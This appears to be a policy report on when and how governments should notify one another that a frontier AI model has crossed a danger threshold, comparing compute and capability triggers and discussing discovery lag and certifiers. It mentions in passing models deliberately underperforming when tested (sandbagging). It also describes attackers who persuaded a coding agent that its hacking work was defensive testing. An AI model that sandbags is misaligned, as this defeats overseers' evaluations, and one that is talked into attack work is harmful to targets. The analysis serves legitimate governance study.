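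The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is already out of date. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ because 10²⁵ would cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to spare their own companies.

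In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the 10²⁵ threshold (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April, tens of models were about to pass the threshold, but the Commission still had not committed to changing it (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). It does not appear to have changed it since. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), too few to examine tens of models very closely.

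### The two triggers side by side

| Question | Compute trigger | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|
| When does the developer know? | Usually before training starts | After testing, though it may have a forecast earlier |
| Would two states get the same answer? | Roughly, if they agree on what to count | Only if they share a test and a burden of proof |
| What could an outsider check? | Chips, electricity and cloud records | Very little without access to the model |
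| How closely does it track danger? | Loosely | More closely, especially for hacking |
| How does it age? | The same number comes to stand for more ability | The threshold can stay put, but the tests become too easy |
| What does a notice reveal? | The scale of a developer's resources | What the model can do and how far ahead its developer is |

A compute trigger allows earlier notice than a capability trigger. Developers reserve thousands of chips in advance, and Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would usually know that its model will exceed a compute threshold one to three weeks before the main training run starts. Training then takes two to six months. A foreign government could therefore hear about a large model several months before anyone could test the finished version for dangerous capabilities.

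However, the early notice would contain little useful information. In the case of the American company whose model breaks into a copy of a well-defended network, the Chinese government would have learned from a compute notice only that a large model was coming. Chinese banks could hardly have acted on that, since the same is true of almost every leading developer. A notice about the test result would arrive later, but it would give the banks a reason to look for weaknesses in their own networks.

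#### What goes into the count

Two governments that both set the threshold at 10²⁵ could still disagree about whether a model crosses it, because they would have to decide which computation counts toward that model. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, shows how large the disagreement could be. Suppose a company uses the 400-billion-parameter model as the teacher for a 30-billion-parameter student, which learns to imitate the teacher's predictions on 5 trillion tokens.

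Training the student takes 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Running the teacher over the same tokens, at 2 FLOP per parameter, takes another 4 × 10²⁴. Erben and colleagues would count both, totaling 4.9 × 10²⁴. But if the teacher had written ordinary text that any developer could reuse, they would count only the student's training. The Commission is stricter about which models count as general-purpose, where the threshold is 10²³. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), developers of distilled models must include the compute used to train the original. If the same rule applied to the 10²⁵ threshold, the student's total would be about 5.3 × 10²⁵.

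The same small model could be at less than a tenth of the compute threshold, about half of it, or five times it, depending on how its training compute is counted. None of these figures would be an error. An agreement would therefore need rules for counting compute as well as a threshold, and developers would soon invent methods that the rules did not mention.

#### What outsiders can see

A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity. Outsiders can look for data centres on satellite images, follow chip sales, or ask cloud companies what their customers rented. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare a developer's estimate of training compute based on hardware with its estimate based on parameters and tokens, and treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as a sign of false reporting. They concede that a determined developer could still report false figures that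 agree with each other, and note that specialised chip features for tracking training runs are not yet available.

These methods work best when training happens in one place. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, write that until recently, frontier developers needed to concentrate their compute at a single site. Barnett considers the possibility that developers could train dangerous models across many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. Governments could monitor smaller clusters or have internet providers look for suspicious traffic, but monitoring smaller clusters is more intrusive, and a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks. Even at a single site, electricity use alone doesn't show whether a company is training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

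Still, an outsider can estimate something about training compute. Without access to an unreleased model, a foreign government can learn almost nothing about what the model can do unless it has very good intelligence sources.

### How well compute tracks danger

Compute serves as a proxy because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models predict text better when developers train them with more compute. Models that predict text better have usually been more capable in general. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) judged compute the most suitable measure for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, though an imperfect proxy for risk. A small model trained with little compute is still unlikely to match the best models across all tasks. But by 2026, capability tracked training compute less closely than when lawmakers chose their thresholds, for four reasons.

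Algorithms keep getting more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer can match the performance of an 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP two years later. Erben and colleagues caution that measuring efficiency at the largest scales is prohibitively expensive, so nobody outside the leading companies knows the current rate very well.

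The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 on V3, and in January 2025 it reported that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming in its own tests.

R1 also illustrates a second problem: a relatively small amount of training at the end can add a lot of ability. Most of R1's improvement in reasoning came from reinforcement learning, a final stage that Erben and colleagues put at about 20% of R1's compute. For Llama 3, they estimated that a comparable late stage took only about 1% as much compute as the main training run. They also cite an experiment on school mathematics problems in which about 2% more compute raised a small model's score from 45% to 68%. That result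 may not carry over to other subjects, since small models seem to be less flexible than large ones.

The EU rule in particular can miss late training when a different company does it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the last stage takes 20% of the total compute, it uses 25% as much as the earlier stages, which is below that threshold. An outside company could therefore repeat the step from V3 to R1 on another developer's model without having to notify the Commission.

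The third reason is inference compute, the computation used to run a model. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The attacker pays for more computing time, but the training compute hasn't changed. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the gain would usually be smaller, but repeated attempts suit hacking because it is obvious when one has worked. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives a reported ratio of training compute to inference compute of about 1 to 4, and predicts a further shift towards inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing threshold regimes it surveyed imposes any duty based on inference compute.

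Fourth, a developer can use distillation to transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one with a fraction of the compute, as with the 30-billion-parameter student. If the teacher model belongs to another company, the student's developer may not know how much compute was used to train it.

#### Which way to move the line

These trends make it unclear whether a government should raise or lower a compute threshold. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a threshold that once covered only the largest models soon covers dozens, which is a reason to raise it. But efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to reach any given dangerous capability, which is a reason to lower it.

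Erben and colleagues would raise the compute threshold over time so that it picks out only the ten to twenty most advanced models. This suits a regulator with a small staff that wants to see what is coming, but it is less suitable for warning a foreign government. If a dangerous ability first appears in a 10²⁶ FLOP model and reaches 10²⁵ FLOP models two or three years later, many more developers will have it by then, including some with poor security. A rising threshold would leave out these later models, even though they may be the ones that terrorists are most likely to obtain.

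### Misses and false alarms

A compute trigger would miss a model like R1. OpenAI had rated o1-preview, an early version of o1, at "medium" for biological risk. R1 matched it in mathematics, but not necessarily in biology. There is little public evidence that any model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP has crossed a leading developer's weapons threshold, but given the efficiency gains since R1's release, it would be surprising if none could.

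Specialised biological models are a clearer gap. A model trained on genetic sequences may be far smaller than a chatbot and still help an expert team design a pathogen. The EU's rules for general-purpose models would probably not cover it, however much compute it used. Biden's order addressed this with a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Harmless models that a compute trigger would catch are easier to find. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download in 2024. A European company that trained an equivalent model today would use almost four times the EU's compute threshold, but other governments would learn nothing of interest from a notice about it. They would also learn nothing of interest from a notice about a very large model trained almost entirely to translate or to generate video.

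A capability trigger avoids these false alarms but causes others, when a harmless model passes a written test or gets a lucky score near the threshold. Its misses are more worrying, because they can leave a dangerous ability undiscovered for months. Testers can't find an ability they don't test for, and they may fail to get a model's best performance. The model may also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, but this doesn't affect a compute count.

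Governments can also tolerate false alarms from a compute trigger much more easily than false alarms from a capability trigger. A needless compute notice wastes a few minutes of an official's time. A mistaken notice that an American model can break into power grids might set off an emergency in Beijing, and officials there would give less attention to the next such notice.

### The cases for compute, capability and both

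The strongest supporters of compute thresholds want to limit AI development, not just report on it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these supporters' treaty proposals, which set thresholds well below those in domestic law. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would begin regulating at 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴ and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. Some add higher tiers. Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above his first threshold, and would prohibit anything above 2.5 × 10²⁵. His treaty would therefore ban the 400-billion-parameter model, which used nearly twice that much compute.

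Miotti and Wasil argue that nobody can anticipate every way AI might cause harm, or every ability that might lead to it. A list of dangerous capabilities will always be incomplete, whereas a limit on compute also applies to dangers no one has thought of. They would also require developers to show that a model is safe, whereas a capability trigger usually applies only after somebody has shown that the model is dangerous. This is a good argument for a precautionary limit but a weaker one for using compute to trigger notification, because a government that receives a notice needs some idea of what to prepare for.

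The low compute thresholds would also produce an enormous number of notices, including notices about students' projects. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed can perform in about five weeks.

Supporters of capability triggers start from what the recipient needs to know. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023), proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When one developer found such an ability, it would pause certain work, and the others would be told and pause related work too. The findings would go to other companies, not governments, but the trigger would still be a measured capability. Much of the case against compute triggers comes from Sara Hooker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed compute thresholds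 are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

The best argument for using a capability trigger alone is that its notices would be useful to the governments receiving them. But someone must first decide which models to test, and proper tests are slow and expensive. Most developers will ignore a rule that requires them to test every model for every danger. If they can choose what to test instead, governments will never be notified about a model that nobody tested.

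This is why many researchers would use both. Heim's paper treats compute as an initial filter that identifies models deserving notification and further evaluation but does not establish how risky they are. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, similarly argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds have different functions and cannot replace one another. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which independent auditors would examine both the models above a compute threshold and their developers' security.

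Capability seems to be the better trigger for notifying foreign governments, and compute the better way to decide which developers must test their models. Compute can be calculated before training, and a capability trigger keeps a large but harmless model from causing alarm abroad. Using both still leaves a gap for small models. If only developers above 10²⁶ FLOP must test, the next model like R1 won't set off the capability trigger either, because nobody will have been required to test it. The EU's power to designate models below its compute threshold partly closes this gap, but only if somebody notices the model first.

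The choice of filter would also affect the two countries differently. American export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, and DeepSeek succeeded by using less compute. A high compute threshold could therefore oblige American companies to test almost every new model while exempting some Chinese models of similar ability. A lower threshold would be fairer but would require more testing for everyone. Washington would probably insist on a lower threshold, or on also testing any model below the threshold that performs about as well as those above it.

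## How late do capabilities come to light?

A developer can test a model properly and still miss a capability that someone else finds a few months later by giving the model better instructions, better software or more time. If the capability is dangerous, foreign governments will have gone those months without a warning, even though the developer and its government followed every rule.

The discovery lag is the time between when a model gains a capability, or the means to use it become available, and when someone establishes that the model has it. This lag barely affects a compute trigger, but with a capability trigger, a long lag could mean that the notice arrives after the attacks it was meant to warn about.

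### Why a finished model can turn out to be more capable

Elicitation means getting the most out of a model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed the techniques known at the time and sorted them into five groups. Developers could write better prompts, have the model generate many answers and pick the best, train it a little more on carefully chosen data, or teach it to use tools such as a web browser. They could also add scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes or work in teams.

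Davidson and colleagues compared these different techniques by estimating how much more training compute would have brought the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40% on a test, and a better prompt raises the score to 50%. If reaching 50% without the prompt would have taken 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the prompt has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many tests and required no training. Techniques that did need further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

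These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also narrow. For example, learning to use a calculator improves a model's arithmetic but not its chemistry. Developers have since built several of the techniques into their models, so they would add less today. The low cost still matters for notification. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, but many people can afford to improve one, so someone other than the developer may discover that the model has crossed a threshold.

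Suppose the American company's model had failed to break into the copy of a well-defended network when the company first tested it. A poor prompt could have been the reason. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best known attacks against a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model kept concluding there was nothing to find. A researcher told it that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible, and later sent a few more short, badly typed messages with hardly any cryptography in them. Within days the model had the idea for an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack is still far too slow to threaten anyone, but the model already had the ability to find it when it was giving up.

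The company's test software could also be at fault. OpenAI was puzzled that its GPT-5.6 Sol model did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. It found that the testing software deleted the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no further training. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, saw a similar effect with a later model. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning. Breaking into a network also takes many steps, and a model that forgets what it has tried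 is unlikely to succeed.

If the prompt and the software are fine, the company could train the model further on hacking exercises, much as DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning to make R1. It could let the model run for longer, or run several copies together so that one can pursue an idea another has dropped. It could also bring in testers who have broken into real networks and can see how close the model came. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability.

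Attackers can do most of this too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a group that built its own scaffold around a commercial coding agent and persuaded the model that it was doing defensive security testing.

### How much difference does effort make?

The best evidence concerns computing time, which testers count in tokens. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking ability by its "time horizon", the length of task it completes 80% of the time, judged by how long a human expert would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes when it could use 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. If two governments had set their threshold at 8 hours, those models would have crossed it with the larger token budget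 but not with the smaller one.

A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A low token limit therefore stops the model before it can finish the long tasks, which tend to be the worrying ones. One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

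An attacker would need little skill or money to exceed the testers' token limits. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical sophistication from the user. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

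Larger token budgets help much less in some other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models more tokens than testers usually allow. Each model attempted every task ten times, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were right. The table shows the average gain across the models.

| Test | Usual limit in tokens | Raised to | Average gain in points |
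|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in mathematics and on expert questions varied widely. Scores on the two software tests hardly rose, probably because testers already allow generous budgets for them, but scores on the medical conversations also hardly rose, even with about 600 times the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues also had results for ten models on 71 of AISI's hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

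AISI suggests that extra time helps most where a model can check its own work, as in hacking. A model that advises a student in a laboratory has to wait for the student's results. So when a test gives a model little time, testers are probably more likely to underestimate its hacking ability than its ability to help with biological weapons, although none of these tests measured weapons work directly.

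The evidence on scaffolding is more mixed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of statistical resamples, about what chance would produce, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token limit for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code barely changed the result. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three scaffolds and found that they changed a model's success rate by at most 8 percentage points, though one could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports somewhat larger differences on a popular programming test, up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

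Replacing one competent scaffold with another usually seems to change little. The big jumps come from repairing a set-up that was holding the model back, or from allowing far more time on long tasks. A developer whose model has just failed can't easily tell whether its own set-up held the model back. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that doesn't describe how they were elicited is only a claim about a testing configuration. A notice to a foreign government that gave only a score would have the same defect.

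### What people found in 2026, and how late

HAWK is a digital signature method designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved its key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack put nobody in danger because HAWK was not yet in use. Finding and checking it took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

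Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the first internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview to 24 February. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published the attack on 28 July. The company had therefore been using the model internally for 14 to 18 weeks when the designers heard about the attack, and for 22 weeks when the public did.

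Most of that delay seems to have come first from nobody trying, and then from the time Anthropic took to write up and disclose the result. The work took a week and used software much like the company's ordinary coding product. The researcher in charge was not an expert in the relevant mathematics and mostly gave advice on project management. Several copies of the model shared the work, and one rejected the crucial idea before another found a way to use it.

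The model kept changing, which may also explain some of the delay. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The version that broke HAWK may likewise have been more capable than the one staff received in February.

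Checking a result can take much longer than finding it. Anthropic confirmed that the HAWK attack worked by running it. The attack on weakened AES is far too slow to run, so two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right, although the model had found it in a week. Anthropic shared advance copies of its findings with the US government. If Chinese banks had been using HAWK, US officials would probably have known about the weakness before the banks did.

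Outside users made the year's other notable discoveries, and did so faster. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours, and Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking. Tyson's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours* (2026) reports that he gave it one image and one prompt. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

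GPT-6 Astra seems not to have been public for long when Tyson's article on Church appeared on 4 October. Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026) had reported on 21 September that a developer had used the model to decode a German radio message. The delay after release was probably a matter of weeks, although OpenAI must have had the model for some time before then. Church needed no special tools, so the delay came from nobody having tried. The letter had been sitting in an online archive because historians had more important problems to solve.

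For at least one other cipher, the models' limits caused the delay. A writer at Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, spent months trying to get leading models to solve it but got no verified solution. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 then solved it with a simple prompt and some encouragement.

Old ciphers are harmless, but the speed of these discoveries should worry anyone who relies on tests before release. Once a model is public, far more people try it on whatever interests them than any company has on its testing team. Church asked Tomokiyo to check his result, but a user who discovered that a model could break into banks might keep it secret.

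### When should the clock start?

A duty to notify needs a start date, from which the US government has seven days to notify Beijing. Suppose the American company finishes training its model on day 0 and lets staff use it from day 20. The model fails to break into the test network, and the company releases it on day 60. On day 150, an engineer tries a new scaffold and the model breaks in. The company repeats the test and confirms the result on day 157, and an outside body certifies it on day 187.

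| The clock starts at | Notice due | Days since release | What Beijing would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training, day 0 | Day 7 | Not yet released | A new model exists |
| First suspicion, day 150 | Day 157 | 97 | The model broke in once, perhaps by luck |
| Confirmation, day 157 | Day 164 | 104 | The model breaks in repeatedly when it has a particular scaffold |
| Certification, day 187 | Day 194 | 134 | The same, and an outside body agrees |

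A seven-day deadline that starts at the end of training doesn't work for an ability that nobody has found, because the US government would break the agreement on day 8 without knowing it. Developers can count the FLOP used in training, but no similar measure shows when a model becomes able to break into a network. The government could protect itself only by sending a notice about every new model, and Beijing would learn no more from those notices than from a compute notice.

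Requiring notice at first suspicion would give governments the earliest useful warning, but it is hard to say when suspicion begins. Anthropic saw signs during training that Mythos Preview would have very strong general abilities, and it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use the model widely. A rule based on first suspicion might have started the notice period then, at least six weeks before the public announcement, although Anthropic had nothing specific to report yet. A company that disliked sending notices could also encourage its staff not to write down their suspicions.

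Confirmation is a firmer date, and by then the company has something a foreign government can use. But the company decides how long confirmation takes. Confirming a network break-in should take only a few days, but Anthropic needed a month to confirm the AES attack, and a company in no hurry could order another round of tests. If the notification deadline runs from certification instead, the outside body that certifies the finding controls the timing, though its finding would carry more weight with the Chinese government.

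It is probably best to start the notification period when the company confirms the result or 30 days after it first records one, whichever comes first. A short early warning could go out before then.

It is harder to judge whether the company should have known sooner. If the scaffold was available from day 0, the discovery lag was 150 days and the company could have tried it before release. If somebody invented it on day 140, the lag was only 10 days and the company was quick.

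In this example, 90 days passed between release and discovery, and 37 days between first suspicion and certification. Governments would gain more from finding the capability sooner than from agreeing on the best date.

### Testing the same model again

Developers could repeat their tests for as long as people use a model. If the American company tested every 60 days after release, it would test on days 120 and 180. Using a scaffold that appeared on day 100, it would find the ability on day 120, a month earlier than in the example. A scaffold that appeared on day 125 might go untried until day 180. On average, a new technique would go untested for half the interval, or 30 days. It would also be sensible to retest after important changes, such as a new checkpoint or a fall in prices that puts larger budgets within ordinary people's reach.

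Repeating known tests is cheap. Running each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks five times, at $10 an attempt, would cost $3,550. The HAWK attack cost far more, and it came from an open-ended search that a fixed set of tasks would probably not have included. Fixed tests also become too easy. Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest hacking tasks on every attempt, even with only 2.5 million tokens, AISI found, so repeating them with that model would reveal nothing.

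Developers could also try to forecast how a model would perform with a larger token budget, without paying for the larger runs. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or roughly 5.4 points each. At that rate, the model would need another 3.7 doublings, or about 660 million tokens per attempt, to reach a hypothetical threshold of 50%.

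Such forecasts can be wrong in both directions. METR's result for Opus 4.5 barely changed with four times the tokens. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by METR researcher joelbkr, describes the opposite surprise with an earlier set of machine-learning problems. He and his colleagues were quietly confident that the models' performance would level off with more attempts, but it kept improving.

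Davidson and colleagues instead suggested a "safety buffer", which means taking protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one that looks hazardous today. AISI's figures give a rough idea of how large the buffer would have to be. The best models' time horizon grew about sevenfold with the larger budget, so if the threshold is an 8-hour task, a tester limited to 2.5 million tokens should treat a horizon of about 70 minutes as a crossing. But newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so last year's buffer may already be too small. With a very large buffer, foreign governments would receive a notice about nearly every leading model.

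### Weights that nobody can recall

The harm from a late discovery depends partly on who holds the weights. If the American company runs the model on its own computers, it can respond on day 150 by blocking dangerous requests or withdrawing the model. If it published the weights on day 60, people have had 90 days to download them, and neither the company nor any government can get the copies back. Anyone with a copy can also train the model further and find abilities that the company never tested for.

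Published weights do make notification less necessary in one respect, because Chinese testers could download the model and examine it themselves, just as American testers can examine Chinese models. The Chinese testers would find it as hard as the company does to elicit the model's capabilities, but they wouldn't have to wait for the company to test for them.

Even if the company keeps its weights private, other developers will catch up. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that models anyone can download were four to eight months behind closed models, and found that the gap had narrowed over two years. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the ability to break into a weakly defended corporate network without human help was no longer limited to a few closed models by August 2026.

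In the example, a downloadable model of similar ability would appear between about day 180 and day 300. If the company had discovered the ability at release and Beijing had heard a week later, Chinese banks would have had roughly four to eight months to prepare. Notice on day 164 would give them between two weeks and four and a half months.

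## Who could certify that a threshold has been crossed?

In the timeline above, the company takes a week to confirm that its model can break into the network, and an outside body takes another 30 days to certify the result. Whether the certificate is worth a month's delay depends on who signs it. Chinese officials would probably give little weight to a certificate from an American intelligence agency, and no American company would invite Chinese engineers to inspect its best model to make the result more convincing. But first the finding has to reach someone in Washington who can act on it.

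### From the laboratory to a foreign capital

A 2024 proposal called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities describes how a finding could be passed on within the United States. A dual-use capability is one that poses a serious risk to security or public safety but may also be useful to defenders. The proposal borrows from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker privately and give them time to fix it before publishing.

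The finder is whoever discovers the capability, which would often be the developer but could be an independent researcher. The finder would report to a coordinator, an office that Congress would designate. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to defenders, such as government agencies, AI companies and firms that rent out computing power. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.

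In the proposal's cyber example, a finder discovers before release that a model is good at cyberattack, and the government and AI developers use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. For the company whose model breaks into the test network, this might mean giving electricity companies access to the model along with the warning, so they can run it against their own systems and repair the weaknesses it finds before anyone else can use it.

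The proposal depends on people agreeing about what to report. Many of the experts interviewed for it thought existing definitions were too vague. Companies that fear punishment for staying silent may then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while companies unsure of their legal protection may report too little.

The United States does not appear to have appointed such a coordinator. The closest thing is probably an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in President Trump's order of 2 June 2026. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) lists the clearinghouse among the order's measures for protecting government systems and infrastructure.

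Adding a foreign government to the list of defenders would be awkward. Chinese banks need the warning as much as American ones do, but the Chinese government also employs hackers, who could benefit from learning that such a model is possible. An office set up to help American defenders would be poorly suited to deciding what to tell the Chinese government.

Several parts of the US government could currently claim a role in that decision. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) understands the tests. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough at hacking to need special treatment. The Treasury leads the talks with China, and under one plan the State Department would run the incident channel. The Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", because the officials who know most about testing models have little power. If each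 of the four offices took a week in turn, the notice would reach Beijing after 28 days instead of the seven allowed in the example.

### What governments can learn now

The June order gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop the tests, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The NSA's director then determines which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this leaves the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body.

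Under President Trump's AI executive order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) quotes the order's conditions for this access, which are confidentiality, protection of intellectual property, and limits on use and disclosure. The order also says it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

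The administration has not published the resulting framework, and several groups have sued to obtain it. The Center for American Progress calls it a secret, de facto licensing system. That seems fair, since the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The framework exempts Chinese models with downloadable weights.

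Keeping the tests classified makes sense for the NSA, because a published threshold could reveal what American hackers and defenders can do. But classified tests would make a poor basis for a notice. American officials could tell Chinese officials that a model had become "covered", but not which tasks it had completed or how many, so the Chinese officials would learn only that the NSA was worried about the model.

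CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. It can make recommendations but cannot block a release. The Energy Department has a longer record with classified testing. The Asia Society reports that its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. Together, these bodies could probably recognize most of the threshold crossings that would concern Beijing, provided the developer gave them access.

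State law may require developers to inform officials about an unreleased model sooner than federal law does. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The company in the example might therefore have to describe its result to that office before it had any duty to tell the federal government. Most other reporting duties in the state laws apply only after an incident.

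Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on sale. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless they cannot find any or can show that the model is as safe as one they have already assessed. European officials could therefore receive a detailed account of an American model's dangerous abilities, but usually only around its release.

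Chinese regulators also see models before release, but they focus mostly on what a chatbot might say, not on dangerous capabilities. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, most of which involve output such as subversive or discriminatory content. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer. A model capable of giving detailed information about weapons could therefore pass by refusing to discuss them. Companies also don't have to submit models that they keep in-house.

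Several Chinese ministries, the security services and the army have an interest in AI, but the Asia Society finds that China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models. If a Chinese company's model broke into a test network, it isn't obvious which official would hear about it first, or whether that official would understand its significance.

### Whose finding would count?

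A certifier needs enough access to reach a sound judgment, but the more access it needs, the more reluctant a developer will be to grant it. The table gives rough answers for the five main candidates, using the hacking example.

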